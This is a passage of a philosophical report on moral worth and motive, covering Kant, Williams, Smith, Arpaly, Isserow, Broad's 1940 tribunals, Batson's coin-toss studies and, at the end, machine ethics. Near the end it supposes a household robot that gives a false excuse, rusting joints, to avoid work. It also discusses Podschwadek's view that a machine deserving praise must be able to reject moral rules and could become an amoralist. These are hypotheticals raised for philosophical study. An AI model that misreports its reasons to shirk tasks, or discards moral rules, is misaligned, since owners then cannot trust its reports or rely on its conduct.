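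In *Moral Schizophrenia and the Paradox of Friendship*, Woodcock (2010) replies that this split need not be as disruptive as Stocker's word "schizophrenia" suggests. For instance, someone may believe friendship is good because it makes people happy, without thinking about the general happiness when she buys her friend grapes. Crisp notes that utilitarians can also say that thinking like the visitor's tends to reduce happiness, but adds that this may miss what is wrong with the visitor. He thinks her case is a more serious problem for Kantians, because Kant held that an act's moral worth comes entirely from the sense of duty.

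The visitor's reply would hurt anyone, but few people would mind hearing the same words from a hospital volunteer who sits with lonely strangers because she thinks somebody should. The patient misses the affection that friends expect from one another. A visit can disappoint as an act of friendship and still be to the visitor's credit, especially if she is tired and hates hospitals.

Williams raises a similar problem with the case of a man who can save either his drowning wife or a stranger. The man has one thought too many if he first checks that he is allowed to choose his wife. As Isserow explains, we expect people who love us to respond to us directly.

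Part of the discomfort comes from the husband's hesitation. Ron Aboodi observes that most readers find it obvious that he should save his wife, so he seems morally naive if he has to work it out. But he could want to do right without thinking about that wish as he saves her, just as an honest shopper can pay without thinking about theft. The example is therefore better evidence against deliberating at the wrong moment than against wanting to do right.

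### Smith's argument from changes of mind

Michael Smith's argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994) starts from what happens when a good person changes her mind about what she ought to do, and does not depend on love or friendship. Suppose Wanda thinks giving to famine relief is optional, until someone convinces her that she ought to give. If she is good and strong-willed, she will now want to give. If she later decides she ought not to, she will lose that motivation. Smith asked why her motivation follows her judgment so reliably.

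Smith considered two explanations of why a good person's motivation changes when her moral judgment does. According to internalism, the judgment itself motivates her, at least if she is rational. Alternatively, she already wanted to do whatever is right, and she now has a new belief about what that is. Smith rejected the second explanation because he thought good people care about the hungry for their own sake, and that wanting to feed them only as a way of doing right would be a fetish. He concluded that internalism is true.

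This conclusion follows only if there is no third explanation. Nathan Howard's *One Desire Too Many* mentions one, from externalists such as David Copp and James Dreier. People may have desires about their own desires. If Wanda wants to be someone who cares about the right things, her friend's argument may lead her to care about the hungry for their own sake. Her wish would then explain how she came to care about the hungry without making them a means to anything.

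Smith's starting point is also open to doubt. When the lecturer misled Ben, his motivation did not follow his judgment, and many people will think better of him for that. If they are right, a good person's motivation does not always follow her moral judgments. So anyone who admires Ben's stubbornness cannot use Smith's argument as it stands.

Howard gives a simpler reason to be suspicious of this wish. To call an act right is to give a verdict on the reasons for and against it. He compares wanting rightness as such to wanting a cheap plastic trophy without caring whether one is the champion. This is a fair criticism of someone who wants only a clean record. But Ada may want to do right because of what rightness stands for, much as most athletes want the trophy because of what it stands for.

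### Uncertain, tired and unsympathetic agents

The wish to do right seems most useful when other motives give no clear direction. *From duty for the right reasons* (Toppinen, 2018) discusses an example from Paulina Sliwa. Anna's sister, who is addicted to alcohol and months behind on her rent, asks Anna for money. Anna doesn't want her sister to become homeless, but she wonders whether more help would keep her from seeking treatment. Anna asks a friend with good judgment, who tells her to refuse, and Anna does.

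Suppose refusing is right because it is best for the sister in the long run. Anna did not know this, so she cannot have refused for that reason. Toppinen suggests she may have acted on the looser thought that refusing was best for her sister, best for everyone, or required by some moral principle. But the only thing these possibilities seem to have in common is that each would make refusing right. It is simpler to say that Anna wanted to do the right thing and trusted her friend to know what it was.

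Arpaly has argued elsewhere that people choose moral advisers who share their values, so Anna may really deserve credit for the concerns that led her to this friend. Isserow replies that a good adviser can make people reconsider those concerns. For example, Anna might have learned that she was giving too much weight to her sister's comfort.

Isserow also describes Meryl, who is tempted to have an affair during a bad time in her marriage. Meryl knows it would devastate her husband, but she is too apathetic for this to move her. She stays faithful because she wants to do what is right. But Arpaly thinks people can act to spare someone's feelings without feeling sympathy at the time, just as a sleeping person can still care about morality. Meryl may therefore have stayed faithful out of concern for her husband, even though she could not feel it.

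To rule out such hidden concern, Isserow invents a counterpart to Huck called Schmuck Finn. Schmuck has the same upbringing but reads some moral philosophy and concludes that slavery is wrong. He still disdains black people, and he accepts that Jim's freedom has value but does not care about it. He helps Jim escape only because he wants to do what is right. Isserow thinks Schmuck deserves praise for questioning his feelings and resisting them.

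Isserow believes that the charge of fetishism relies on a crude picture of conscience, which she names after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience in the Disney film. On this picture, conscience is a list of rules to consult when tempted. She argues that a mature conscience also involves asking whether the rules are the right ones and recognising that other people's interests matter. Someone who acts from such a conscience is not obeying rules for their own sake.

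This is a good answer to the charge, but it makes Schmuck harder to interpret. If he deserves credit partly because he recognises Jim's claim to freedom, his wish to do right is not the only thing in his favour. Isserow can reply that Schmuck recognises this claim only intellectually and would not have acted on it without the wish.

A critic can accept that the wish to do right is useful and still deny that it gives actions moral worth. Kant took this view of sympathy, which he thought people should encourage even though it gives actions no moral worth. Arpaly suggests that critics like her could say the same about the wish to do right and call it a good backup motive in people who know enough about morality.

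### What Howard concedes and rejects

Howard also thinks that the wish to do right can be valuable, especially when a person's concern for others is too weak to move her. But he thinks its value lies only in helping her pursue the ends that morality is properly about, such as other people's welfare. He takes no official position on whether the wish can ever deprive an act of moral worth. He suspects that Williams and Smith should have objected only to people who act solely from the wish to do right, an objection that would still apply to Schmuck.

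Howard rejects Sliwa's claim that an act has moral worth only if the agent wants to do right and knows that the act is right. His counterexample is an imaginary footballer, Renaldo, who is too modest to believe that any of his plays are great and just tries to put the ball in the net. His plays are still great, and not by accident, because they come from talent and training. Howard thinks Huck Finn can likewise do right non-accidentally without believing that he is doing right.

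Howard also answers Sliwa's objection that Jean's motive for giving her friend a lift could easily have led her to do wrong. He compares Jean with a striker who scores from a difficult position. If the ball had landed a centimetre to the left, the same kick would have missed, but a good player would have kicked it differently. Likewise, if giving the lift had meant leaving a neighbour to die, a good person would have acted from a different motive.

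The football comparison shows that people can do something well without knowing that they are. It is less helpful for understanding motives, because a goal is just as great if the striker cares only about his wages. In Kant's example, by contrast, the shopkeeper's honesty has no moral worth if he is honest only out of self-interest.

Howard adds that Sliwa's argument assumes that moral worth requires doing what is right given all the facts. If a nurse has misleading evidence that a patient needs one antidote when he needs another, giving the first is right on her evidence but wrong given the facts. Howard argues that it was no fluke that Jean did what was right on her evidence. If her evidence made it right to give the lift, it also gave her good reason to believe it was right, and a good person responds to such evidence.

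He ends by tentatively suggesting a compromise. A motive has two parts, a fact that moves the agent and a goal. Two people may go to a baseball game because the Chicago Cubs are playing, one hoping to see them win and the other to see them lose. Perhaps a morally worthy agent acts because she believes the act is right, but her goal is something like another person's welfare. Ada would qualify if the thought that she ought to return the wallet made her want the owner to have it back. But this proposal would deny credit to Huck, whom Howard has just defended.

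### Isserow's pluralism

In *Moral Worth: Having it Both Ways* (2020), Isserow argues that either concern can give an act moral worth. She adds that neither is worthier in itself, though one may be better in particular circumstances.

Someone who agrees with Kant might rank duty higher because it can defeat contrary inclinations. Isserow points out that sympathy can do this too. A sympathetic person may also want to keep her money, and she has to overcome that desire before she can give it away.

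Isserow also disagrees with Ross that having both motives makes an act better. Suppose a friend immediately lends her money for a flight to an important job interview. Isserow thinks the loan would be less admirable if the friend had also felt the need to consider whether it was morally right. Similarly, she thinks a more compassionate Schmuck would deserve praise for something else, because he would not have had to overcome the same hatred.

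The loan example is unconvincing because the second friend stops to deliberate, as Williams's rescuer did. A friend could lend the money immediately, both because she believes in helping friends and because Isserow needs it. Her belief does not seem to detract from the act.

### Arpaly's reply

Arpaly argues that pluralism is inconsistent, whichever concern turns out to confer moral worth:

1. If a motive confers moral worth on right acts, people do not deserve blame for wrong acts they do purely from that motive, unless they deceived themselves or their ignorance was culpable.
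2. Some people do wrong purely from the wish to do right, because they honestly believe that the act is right.
3. So if the wish to do right confers moral worth, an honest belief that an act is right excuses the agent from blame.
4. If believing that an act is right excuses an agent from blame, believing that an act is wrong disqualifies her from credit.
5. So if the wish to do right confers moral worth, Huck deserves no credit for helping Jim, because he believed it was wrong.
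6. But if concern for the right-making reasons confers moral worth, Huck does deserve credit.

The two concerns therefore cannot both confer moral worth.

To support the fourth step, Arpaly compares moral mistakes with factual ones. If Eve gives Sasha poison because she honestly believes it is vitamins, she is not to blame. If she gives him vitamins believing they are poison, she deserves no credit, even if she only wanted to watch him swallow a purple pill. Arpaly thinks that if moral ignorance excuses people at all, it must work the same way.

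But Eve's mistake, unlike Huck's, prevents her from acting on the fact that makes her act right. She believes the pills are poison, so she cannot be giving them to Sasha for the sake of his health. Huck can still respond to Jim as a person while believing that he is doing wrong. A pluralist can therefore say that any good motive counts in an agent's favour, including Huck's and that of someone who does wrong while honestly trying to do right. This reply rejects the fourth step, and Arpaly would have to show that factual mistakes rule out credit for some reason other than the missing motive.

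Isserow could also challenge the first step, because she thinks the wish to do right earns credit only if the agent's moral belief is justified. A slaveholder whose belief was honest but unjustified would then have no claim to an excuse. However, she would still have to excuse anyone whose false moral belief was justified.

She also suspects that Huck is too young to act against duty in the full sense. That doesn't apply to Arpaly's example of Ted, an adult who believes that drinking is immoral. Ted buys his friend Clarissa a drink because she is in a crisis and he knows it will help her talk. If Ted deserves credit, adults can deserve credit for right acts they believe to be wrong.

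Arpaly argues that the compromise of giving the wish to do right only partial credit leads to the same problem. Suppose a woman's motive is four-fifths concern for welfare, autonomy and fairness, and one-fifth concern for "morality", which she sincerely believes includes racial purity. If that last fifth leads her to do wrong, either she deserves blame, and this mixture of motives cannot confer full moral worth, or her false belief excuses her. If it excuses her, Arpaly says, then Huck must lose his credit because of his own false belief. But this inference again relies on the fourth step.

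### Toppinen on what a moral judgment is

So far, this report has treated Ada's concern and Ben's as two separate motives. Toppinen thinks they seem separate because most people assume cognitivism, the view that moral beliefs represent acts as having moral properties, much as other beliefs represent things as having shapes or prices. If Ada acts on such a belief, her reason is that the act is right, which is a different reason from the owner's distress.

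A person can have both motives without connecting them. In one of Toppinen's examples, Michonne can save a village by luring zombies away from it. Her guru tells her that this is right but not why. She wants to do right and, separately, wants to protect the villagers. As she runs off, the guru shouts that luring the zombies away is right because it protects the villagers. Michonne now knows why her act is right, but Toppinen thinks this knowledge adds nothing to its moral worth, because her moral judgment still does not motivate her through her concern for the villagers.

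He proposes to solve this with expressivism, the view that moral judgments consist at least partly of attitudes similar to desires. On one version, Michonne's judgment that she should lure the zombies away consists of her approval of acts that protect others and her belief that this act would do so. When she acts on that judgment, she is therefore acting to protect others. Her wish to do right and her concern for the villagers are then the same motive, described in two ways.

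This would also explain why the extremist Ron deserves no credit for sparing Tamara. His judgment that he must not kill her would consist partly of an attitude to killing Jews in particular, so in acting on it he would not be responding to what makes killing her wrong. Schmuck's case is harder to explain, because if judging that he should free Jim already involves an attitude in favour of Jim's freedom, he may not be as indifferent to it as Isserow supposes.

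Toppinen admits that expressivism is very controversial, though he notes that its defenders need not deny that there are moral truths. He also leaves open what expressivists should say about someone who does not know which features of an act matter morally. Such a person lacks the settled approval that her judgment would consist of. Toppinen's account is therefore incomplete for the person who seems to most need a general wish to do right.

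### Disagreements about motives and about worth

Some of these disagreements are about what moves people. Smith and his externalist critics disagree about how a new moral judgment produces a new motive. Other questions about motives are whether Meryl still cares about her husband when she feels nothing, and whether Ada's concern and Ben's are really separate.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed about the motives. Isserow and Arpaly could agree on everything that went on in Schmuck's mind and still disagree about whether he deserves credit, perhaps partly because they expect different things of moral worth. Isserow wants the term to recognise the moral achievements of all sorts of people, including deeply flawed ones, and overcoming hatred is one. Arpaly thinks moral worth depends on how closely a motive's content is related to morality, and that neither reliability nor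 good results can make up for the wrong content.

One could then say that Schmuck deserves one kind of esteem and Huck another. Arpaly doubts that the dispute can be resolved so easily. When philosophers disagree about whether to blame a Nazi who honestly believed he had a duty to kill, they do not seem to be talking about two kinds of blame. She also thinks we can ask whether a good person would react to the lecture on wallets like Ada or like Ben.

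Ben reacts better to that lecture only because it is false. Arpaly's original characters both act perfectly before they hear their lecture, so any lesson that changes what they do must be a bad one. Ordinary people also have true lessons to learn. If Ben were helping Herman's art thief with his heavy box and someone convinced him that he ought to stop, he would do better to react like Ada.

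## How anyone can tell which motive moved an agent

A philosopher can decide what moves the people in an invented example, but the British tribunals that dealt with conscientious objectors in 1940 had to find out why they refused to fight. Broad thought Parliament had set the tribunals an impossible task.

### The tribunals of 1940

A man could claim exemption from military service if he had a "conscientious objection" to taking part in war. Broad held that whether such a refusal was conscientious depended mainly on the man's motives.

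Suppose Xavier tells a tribunal that he refuses to fight because killing is wrong. He means it, but he is also afraid of being killed. He has motives for fighting too, since he dislikes seeming cowardly and wants to join his friends in the army. To apply Broad's tests, we would have to know what Xavier would have done without the fear, and what he would have done without his conscience, but he has never been in either situation. He has been frightened since the war began, so he has never seen what he would choose when calm.

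Broad concluded that people can seldom be justified in feeling very sure that their own acts are conscientious. He thought it must be almost impossible to decide rationally whether someone else's acts are, because Xavier knows how his fear and his scruples feel, while the tribunal has only what he says and does. Broad considered this a strong reason against having tribunals, or any exemption on grounds of conscience, though he admitted there were reasons on the other side. He ended his paper by expressing sympathy for the "well-meaning men" who had to deal with questions "to which God alone can know the answer".

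But a tribunal can have good evidence without being certain. Civil courts often have to decide what would have happened if a driver had been sober or a doctor had read the chart, and they only need to find one answer more likely than the other. A tribunal could do something similar with Xavier by offering him work as a stretcher-bearer, which is about as dangerous as fighting. If he accepts, fear alone probably did not keep him out of the army. It could also offer him a safe job filling bombs. If he turns that down, his conscience would probably be enough to keep him out even without the fear.

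These offers are rough versions of Broad's tests, and their obvious weakness is that each changes more than one motive. People admire stretcher-bearers, so Xavier's dislike of seeming cowardly now favours saying yes. He can also guess which answers will impress the tribunal. So Broad was right that the tribunals could not be sure, but too quick to conclude that they could not do the job satisfactorily.

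Some sceptics argued that moral motives never move anyone, partly because people often have other motives as well and mistake one kind for the other. Broad accepted that people make these mistakes. They may take their fear of discovery for remorse, or their wish for comfort or safety for a wish to do right. But he denied that this shows there are no moral motives or emotions, and even thought that people's awareness of such mistakes suggests that moral emotions exist. That last argument is weak, because knowing that people sometimes mistake a curtain for a ghost is no evidence that ghosts exist.

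### Kant's "dear self"

Kant had raised a related doubt in the *Groundwork*, where he wrote that experience can never establish with complete certainty a single case in which someone did a dutiful act purely from duty. Even when we examine ourselves as hard as we can and find nothing except duty that could have moved us to make a great sacrifice, we cannot rule out a hidden impulse of self-love, or what Kant called the "dear self". He thought people like to flatter themselves by claiming a nobler motive than the one they had.

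Kant doubts whether an agent knows all of his motives. Broad doubts whether even an agent who does know them all can tell what he would have done without some of them. Kant's doubt is more serious for the conscript George, who enlisted from duty alone, because calling duty his only motive requires ruling out every other. Broad's is more serious for Harold, who admits that he also disliked seeming cowardly.

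This passage is hard to reconcile with Kant's earlier remark that one can easily tell whether someone acts from duty or from self-interest. Perhaps he meant only that self-interest is easy to suspect when the agent obviously profits, as the shopkeeper does. If self-love can also secretly motivate a sacrifice, the absence of an obvious profit is weak evidence that the agent acted from duty.

Kant did not think his doubt weakened anyone's duties. He wrote that people ought to be sincere in friendship even if there has never been a sincere friend. But anyone who wants to credit a person for a particular act needs some evidence that it came from the right motive.

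### Batson's coin

Psychologists cannot observe self-interested motives directly, but they can put people in situations where doing right and appearing to do right require different sacrifices. Daniel Batson and his colleagues began running such experiments in the 1990s. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) describes the procedure. Each participant had to assign one task to himself or herself and another to a second participant. One task was easy and could earn a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, while the other was boring and earned nothing. The participant decided in private and would never meet the other person, who would not know that anyone had made a choice.

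In the first study in *In a Very Different Voice*, the experimenters did not mention morality. Sixteen of the 20 participants took the better task, though only one said afterwards that this was moral. In the next study, the experimenters suggested tossing a coin as a fair method. Ten of the 20 participants tossed it, and nine of those ten took the better task.

If ten people each toss a fair coin, nine or more of them will win only about 1% of the time. About five of the ten should have won honestly, so about four probably lost and took the better task anyway. The result is good evidence that somebody cheated, but it does not show which people did.

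Batson and his colleagues then made cheating harder to disguise by labelling the sides of the coin, so that nobody could be confused about who had won. The results stayed much the same. In one experiment they also watched secretly through a small gap. According to Sie, participants who ignored a losing toss rated the morality of their choice at 5.56 on a scale from 1 to 9, while those who took the better task without tossing rated theirs at 3.89. In *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, Batson, Thompson and Chen therefore rejected the idea that honest winners explain why people who toss the coin think better of themselves.

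This finding supports Kant's suspicion of self-reports. Tossing a coin and ignoring the result is no fairer than not tossing it, but people who did this rated themselves more highly than those who didn't toss. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) argued that people can do this because they don't compare their actions with their own standards. When the experimenters hung a mirror in the room, which makes people more aware of themselves, winning tosses were no longer suspiciously frequent.

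#### Rival explanations

Batson calls wanting to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires "moral hypocrisy". But someone who ignores a losing toss may have meant to obey it when they tossed the coin. *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* uses the term "overpowered integrity" for people who intend to do right but give up when they see what they would have to sacrifice. In a version of the experiment where doing a task badly could bring electric shocks, only 30% used the coin and everyone took the better task. Many of these people may have wanted to be fair until being fair meant risking shocks. So an experimenter who sees a participant lose the toss and cheat still does not know why the participant tossed the coin.

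Researchers also disagree about whether the cheats fool themselves. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reports three later studies in which 256 participants played a game where one player decides how to divide money with another. They were willing to let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result, which suggests that they knew what they were doing and wanted to look good to others. If so, people in these cases know their own motives but conceal them.

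Sie objects that taking the better task may not have been wrong. In her example, two people kneel at the same moment to pick up a stranger's spilled groceries, and both see an expensive bracelet. Ignoring the owner's claim, they might reasonably toss a coin for it. But if one person arrives first and sees the bracelet alone, she need not offer an equal chance to the next person who arrives. A participant put in charge of the tasks by the experimenter may be more like the person who arrived first. When participants in the first study rated taking the better task at only 4.4, they may have meant that they could have been kinder, not that they had done wrong.

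If Sie is right, we cannot be sure what the participants judged or what moved them, so we cannot tell whether they acted against their consciences. Asking them for a numerical rating does not settle this, especially after an experimenter has told them that other people consider a coin flip fairest.

Sie notes that the groups in Batson's experiments were also often small, and there appears to be no preregistered direct replication of the coin task. (Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting data.) A different study of hypocrisy had found that people forgive selfish behaviour more readily in members of their own group. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* tested this with samples of 610 and 606 people, and the FLoRA Replication Atlas, in its entry *Moral Hypocrisy*, records that the results did not replicate the original.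 That failure is a reason to repeat the coin studies with larger groups, though it is not direct evidence against them.

### How observers judge a charitable act that pays

Other experiments study how onlookers judge the agent. In *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014), 162 adults read about a man who volunteers for several hours a week at a woman's workplace because he wants to go out with her. Some read that she works at a homeless shelter and others that she works at a coffee shop. Readers rated his morality lower when he did some good by helping at the shelter (4.75 on a scale from 1 to 9) than when he helped at the coffee shop (5.62). People who read both stories rated him about equally in each, at 5.11 and 5.33, and recognised that helping at the shelter was more beneficial.

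In another experiment, 93 participants imagined hiring a fundraiser who takes a share of the proceeds. Those who imagined running a charity gave up an average of $173,470 to avoid hiring him, while those who imagined running a company gave up $59,090. Another 145 participants judged a shop owner who wants good publicity and either donates millions to charity or spends the money on advertising.

Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated the fundraiser and shop-owner experiments with 501 Americans, in a preregistered study. Hafenbrädl (2026), in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, repeated the volunteer experiment with 798 people, also preregistered. In each case, readers again rated the agent lower when a charity benefited:

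| Agent | Original: charity | Original: no charity | Replication: charity | Replication: no charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Volunteer** | 4.75 | 5.62 | 4.63 | 5.33 |
| **Fundraiser** | 5.53 | 6.24 | 5.16 | 5.74 |
| **Shop owner** | 5.70 | 6.34 | 5.28 | 6.76 |

The difference for the shop owner was only borderline significant in the original experiment, but it was large in the replication.

None of the philosophers' rules for moral worth implies these ratings. Kant would deny moral worth to the volunteer in the shelter, but he would not rank him below the same man in a coffee shop. Ross would count the man's motive as neutral in both places.

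Newman and Cain's explanation is that readers compare a man who helps for selfish reasons with someone who helps unselfishly, and so rate him lower, but don't make that comparison when a man serves coffee for selfish reasons. When the experimenters reminded readers that the shop owner could have spent the donation on advertising instead, his rating rose from 5.70 to 6.53. When they reminded readers that the advertiser could have donated to charity, his rating fell from 6.34 to 5.49. The replication found the same reversal.

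Observers think about what might have happened, but they do not apply Broad's tests, which concern what this man would have done without his selfish motive. They seem to ask what a better man would have done, which is closer to Ross's comparison with an ideally good man.

Hafenbrädl argues that readers object mainly to a false claim to credit. When the volunteer told the woman from the start that he was only there to get a date with her, readers no longer rated him lower at the shelter (5.07) than at the coffee shop (5.09). In another experiment, a hotel owner cleaned up a beach purely to attract tourists. Readers rated him at 6.53 if he advertised the clean-up and 6.98 if he kept quiet about it, although he earned the same amount. The rating was 7.15 if he renovated his kitchen instead. If Hafenbrädl is right, Carla could avoid much of the disapproval by saying on the doorstep that she has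 come for the reward.

These experiments reveal less about composite motives than their subject suggests, because the volunteer helps *only* to impress the woman. His act has two good effects but one motive. More importantly, readers learn the motive from the story, so their answers show what people do once they know a motive, not how reliably they can identify one.

### Motives as a guide to future conduct

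In one of Hafenbrädl's experiments, 401 participants each read about eight helpful acts, such as a man returning a lost wallet to its owner. The experiment randomly paired these acts with reasons, such as wanting to help people in need, wanting to feel good, or wanting praise. Participants rated people who helped because they wanted praise, trust, status or to be liked below people who had merely bought some novels or gone for a hike. They thought better of those who helped in order to feel good. They rated helpers highly when the story gave no reason, so they seem to have assumed a decent motive unless told otherwise.

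Participants also predicted whether each person would do other helpful things, such as giving blood or donating old clothes, and their predictions closely followed their moral ratings. This makes sense because someone who returns a wallet for praise has no reason to return the next one if nobody will hear about it.

In their review *How inferred motives shape moral judgements*, Carlson, Bigman and Gray (2022) conclude that people judge character by motives even when the person has not acted, and that inferring a motive helps them predict what someone will do. People can also be more lenient about harmful acts when the motives are principled. In *Good deeds gone bad*, Carlson and Zaki (2018) found that people consider those who help out of self-interest less altruistic than those who do not help at all. Harrell and Traeger (2026) confirmed this finding in *Replication and extension of Carlson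 and Zaki (2018)*.

Carlson and colleagues also call for research that directly examines when and how people infer motives. A tribunal has to make this inference correctly, but experiments that tell participants the motive don't test it.

### What changing one incentive can show

Experimenters can learn about people's motives without asking about them, by changing one incentive and seeing whether behaviour changes. When Batson's participants learned that the other person would hear how they had divided the tasks, the share who flipped a coin to decide rose from 50% to 80%, but participants took the better task as often as before. At least some of them evidently cared more about appearing fair than about dividing the tasks fairly.

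Suppose researchers leave 200 identical wallets around a city and put a card promising a reward in half of them, chosen at random. People return 80 of the 100 wallets with a card and 60 of the 100 without. If we ignore chance variation, the promise raised the number of returns by 20.

If the promise never put anyone off, exactly 20 of the 80 people who returned a wallet with a card needed the promise to do so. But it may have insulted some finders who would otherwise have returned the wallet, as the cash bounty insulted the conscript. In that case, more than 20 of the 80 must have needed the promise, but no more than 40, because only 40 in 100 finders keep the wallet when there is no promise. So if Dev is one of the 80, and nothing else is known about him, the chance that he needed the promise is between 25% and 50%. Leaving more wallets would make the estimates of the two return rates more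 precise, but it would not narrow this range.

The experiment also reveals little about the motives of the 60 people who returned a wallet without a card. They may have acted from duty, sympathy or habit, and some may have hoped for a reward that nobody had promised. Broad's tests require removing the motive itself, and researchers cannot remove the hope of a reward, even when they remove the promise of one.

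Observing one person on many occasions gives better evidence of her motive. If a shopkeeper gives correct change to experts and children, in busy markets and quiet ones, whether or not anyone could catch her, it becomes hard to believe that she is honest for the sake of profit. But her motive can still vary from day to day. She may usually act from principle, yet one day be tempted to cheat and give correct change only because she notices a policeman.

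### Whether the pattern is enough

One can reply that people rarely need to know which motive moved someone on a particular occasion. Someone choosing a cashier, a friend or a babysitter wants to know what the person is likely to do, and the person's pattern of behavior is the best guide. Mill, too, was mainly interested in motives as signs of character. Research on inferred motives suggests that most people usually treat them that way.

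This is a good reply for judgments of character, but not for judgments of a single act's moral worth. Isserow's selfish Don performs one brave rescue. Anyone who judged it by his record would wrongly conclude that he wanted to be in the newspapers, though it is the act for which he deserves the most credit.

A tribunal is in between, because it must judge a single refusal but can ask about a man's whole life. It can find out whether Xavier opposed war before he was in danger of being called up, and whether he ever gave up anything for his beliefs. A man of 20 may not have much of a record, and a recent convert to pacifism has a misleading one. But Parliament could have made the task easier by exempting men for a settled opposition to war, whatever else moved them to refuse. Xavier could then have admitted that he was also afraid without hurting his case.

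## Machines that act from moral motives

Broad's tests may be easier to apply to machines than to people, if machines have anything like motives. An engineer can sometimes delete one of a machine's goals and run it again in the same situation, whereas the tribunal could not take away Xavier's fear to see whether he would still refuse to fight.

Suppose a cleaning robot at a railway station finds a wallet and takes it to the lost property office. The robot has done much the same thing as Ada, Ben and Carla. We would have to know whether it acted voluntarily, whether it judged that it ought to return the wallet, and what motivated it before we could classify its action with any of theirs.

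### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorted agents by their relation to ethics:

- **Ethical impact agents** have good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- **Implicit ethical agents** have ethical considerations built into their design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount.
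- **Explicit ethical agents** can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what they should do, and find reasonable answers when principles conflict.
- **Full ethical agents** can do this too, and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something), as normal adults do.

Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit agents, because full ones may never exist and implicit ones are too simple. He described explicit agents as acting from ethics, not merely according to it.

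This sounds like Kant's distinction between acting from duty and acting in accordance with it. The cash machine resembles Kant's shopkeeper, since it gives everyone the right money, including children. But Moor defined explicit agents by what they can work out, which is a matter of judgment. A robot could work out that it ought to return a wallet, but return it only because its program rewards it for avoiding complaints. It would then resemble Carla, who also judged that she ought to return hers.

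Moor filled this gap by describing explicit agents as if they also wanted to do the right thing. He borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational creature with beliefs and desires. People take this stance when they say that a word processor corrects their spelling because it believes they made a mistake. Moor accepted that they can say this without thinking the computer really believes anything. But then such descriptions cannot show that a robot acts from ethics, since we could equally describe the cash machine as wanting to be honest.

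He also proposed testing a robot's ethical competence by asking it to justify its decisions. That would test its judgment but might not reveal its motives, since people who cheated on Batson's coin toss could probably have justified their decisions too.

### Whether machines act voluntarily

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, deny that machines act voluntarily. For Aristotle, a voluntary act has its source in an agent who knows the particular facts. Sison and Redín argue that a machine has no will of its own because its power supply and goals come from outside, though it can choose the means to those goals. In their view, it also understands nothing, because it only follows mechanical rules. They conclude that machines' behavior is closer to involuntary action, since their algorithms force them from outside and they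 operate in ignorance.

For the same reason, Sison and Redín reject Moor's distinction between acting according to ethics and acting from it. They say a cash machine is reliable, and that calling it honest is like a child calling a favourite doll good. They think an explicit ethical agent would also just be following an algorithm, and that it makes no real difference whether the algorithm contains ethical rules.

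The argument about goals would also count against Ben, who did not choose to be sympathetic and whose sympathy may come from his genes and his parents. As Queloz argued, if voluntary action had to be free of every outside influence, nobody would ever act voluntarily. Aristotle's requirement was weaker. The man in his example who is carried off by the wind contributes nothing, whereas the station robot detects the wallet and plans a route to the office. Aristotle also counted the acts of children and animals as voluntary, although they do not choose their appetites.

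The argument about ignorance is better. If the robot represents the wallet only as a small brown object that belongs in the left-hand bin, it is like the woman who returned a coat without knowing there was a wallet in the pocket. A more sophisticated robot might represent the wallet as something a traveller has lost and will want back. Sison and Redín would say it still does not understand this because it is only processing ones and zeros, but someone could also describe Ben as only firing neurons.

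In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) counts behaviour as autonomous if we can explain it as the result of a physical mechanism and can also reasonably explain it by the agent's own reasons. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only the first kind of explanation. Holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both.

Hooker imagines asking a household robot why it has not done the dishes. It answers that its joints are beginning to rust and that its mechanic advised it to avoid water. Hooker thinks it is rational to regard the robot as an agent if he can routinely talk to it like this, even if he knows its program well enough to predict everything it does.

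He then argues that such a machine must be ethical:

1. If a reason justifies my act, it justifies the same act for anyone to whom the reason applies.
2. So if I lie because it is convenient, I adopt a policy of lying when convenient for everyone.
3. If everyone followed this policy, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer be convenient.
4. My reason for lying is therefore incoherent and cannot explain what I do.
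5. Behaviour that no coherent reason explains is not action, so every genuine action is ethical.

The fourth step is hard to accept. A swindler who lies because it is convenient knows that most people don't lie for that reason, which is why he expects the lie to work. His reason fully explains the lie, even if it does not justify it. Hooker's conclusion would also eliminate half of the classes in this report. It implies that Nora, who took a colleague's pudding, and Quentin, who takes whatever he likes on principle, did not act at all if what they did was unethical.

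Hooker's idea of two explanations still holds without this conclusion, but it needs a way to check a machine's stated reasons, which may not be the ones that made it act. A robot programmed to avoid heavy work could blame rust simply because owners accept that excuse. To find out whether rust was the real reason, we would have to repair the robot's joints and see whether it then washes up.

### Being able to reject the rules

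A machine that has reasons may still deserve no credit for acting on them. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, argues that a machine deserves moral praise only if it endorses the moral rules it follows. His example is a maintenance robot called MU14. Its colleague Frank, who is slightly drunk, is blocking a doorway and refuses to move. MU14 has three relevant beliefs:

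- **A:** Using its taser on Frank would clear the doorway.
- **B:** Using the taser on him would be wrong.
- **C:** It is good to accept B as a valid judgment about A.

If MU14 had refrained only because it expected punishment, it would have been like the shopkeeper. With belief C, it accepts the moral rule as binding in itself. Podschwadek adds that the robot needs something like a desire in order to act on these beliefs.

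MU14's engineers gave it a desire to follow moral rules but did not make that desire permanent. Podschwadek sets up the case this way because he thinks a robot can endorse a rule only if it could also reject it. He compares a machine that can only follow the rules to a sharp knife, which is a good knife but does not deserve praise. A machine that can reject moral rules might do so for intelligent reasons. For example, it might notice that the rules conflict and leave many cases unresolved, and so decide to give them less weight or none. Anyone who builds a machine that can deserve praise therefore risks building an amoralist like Rufus.

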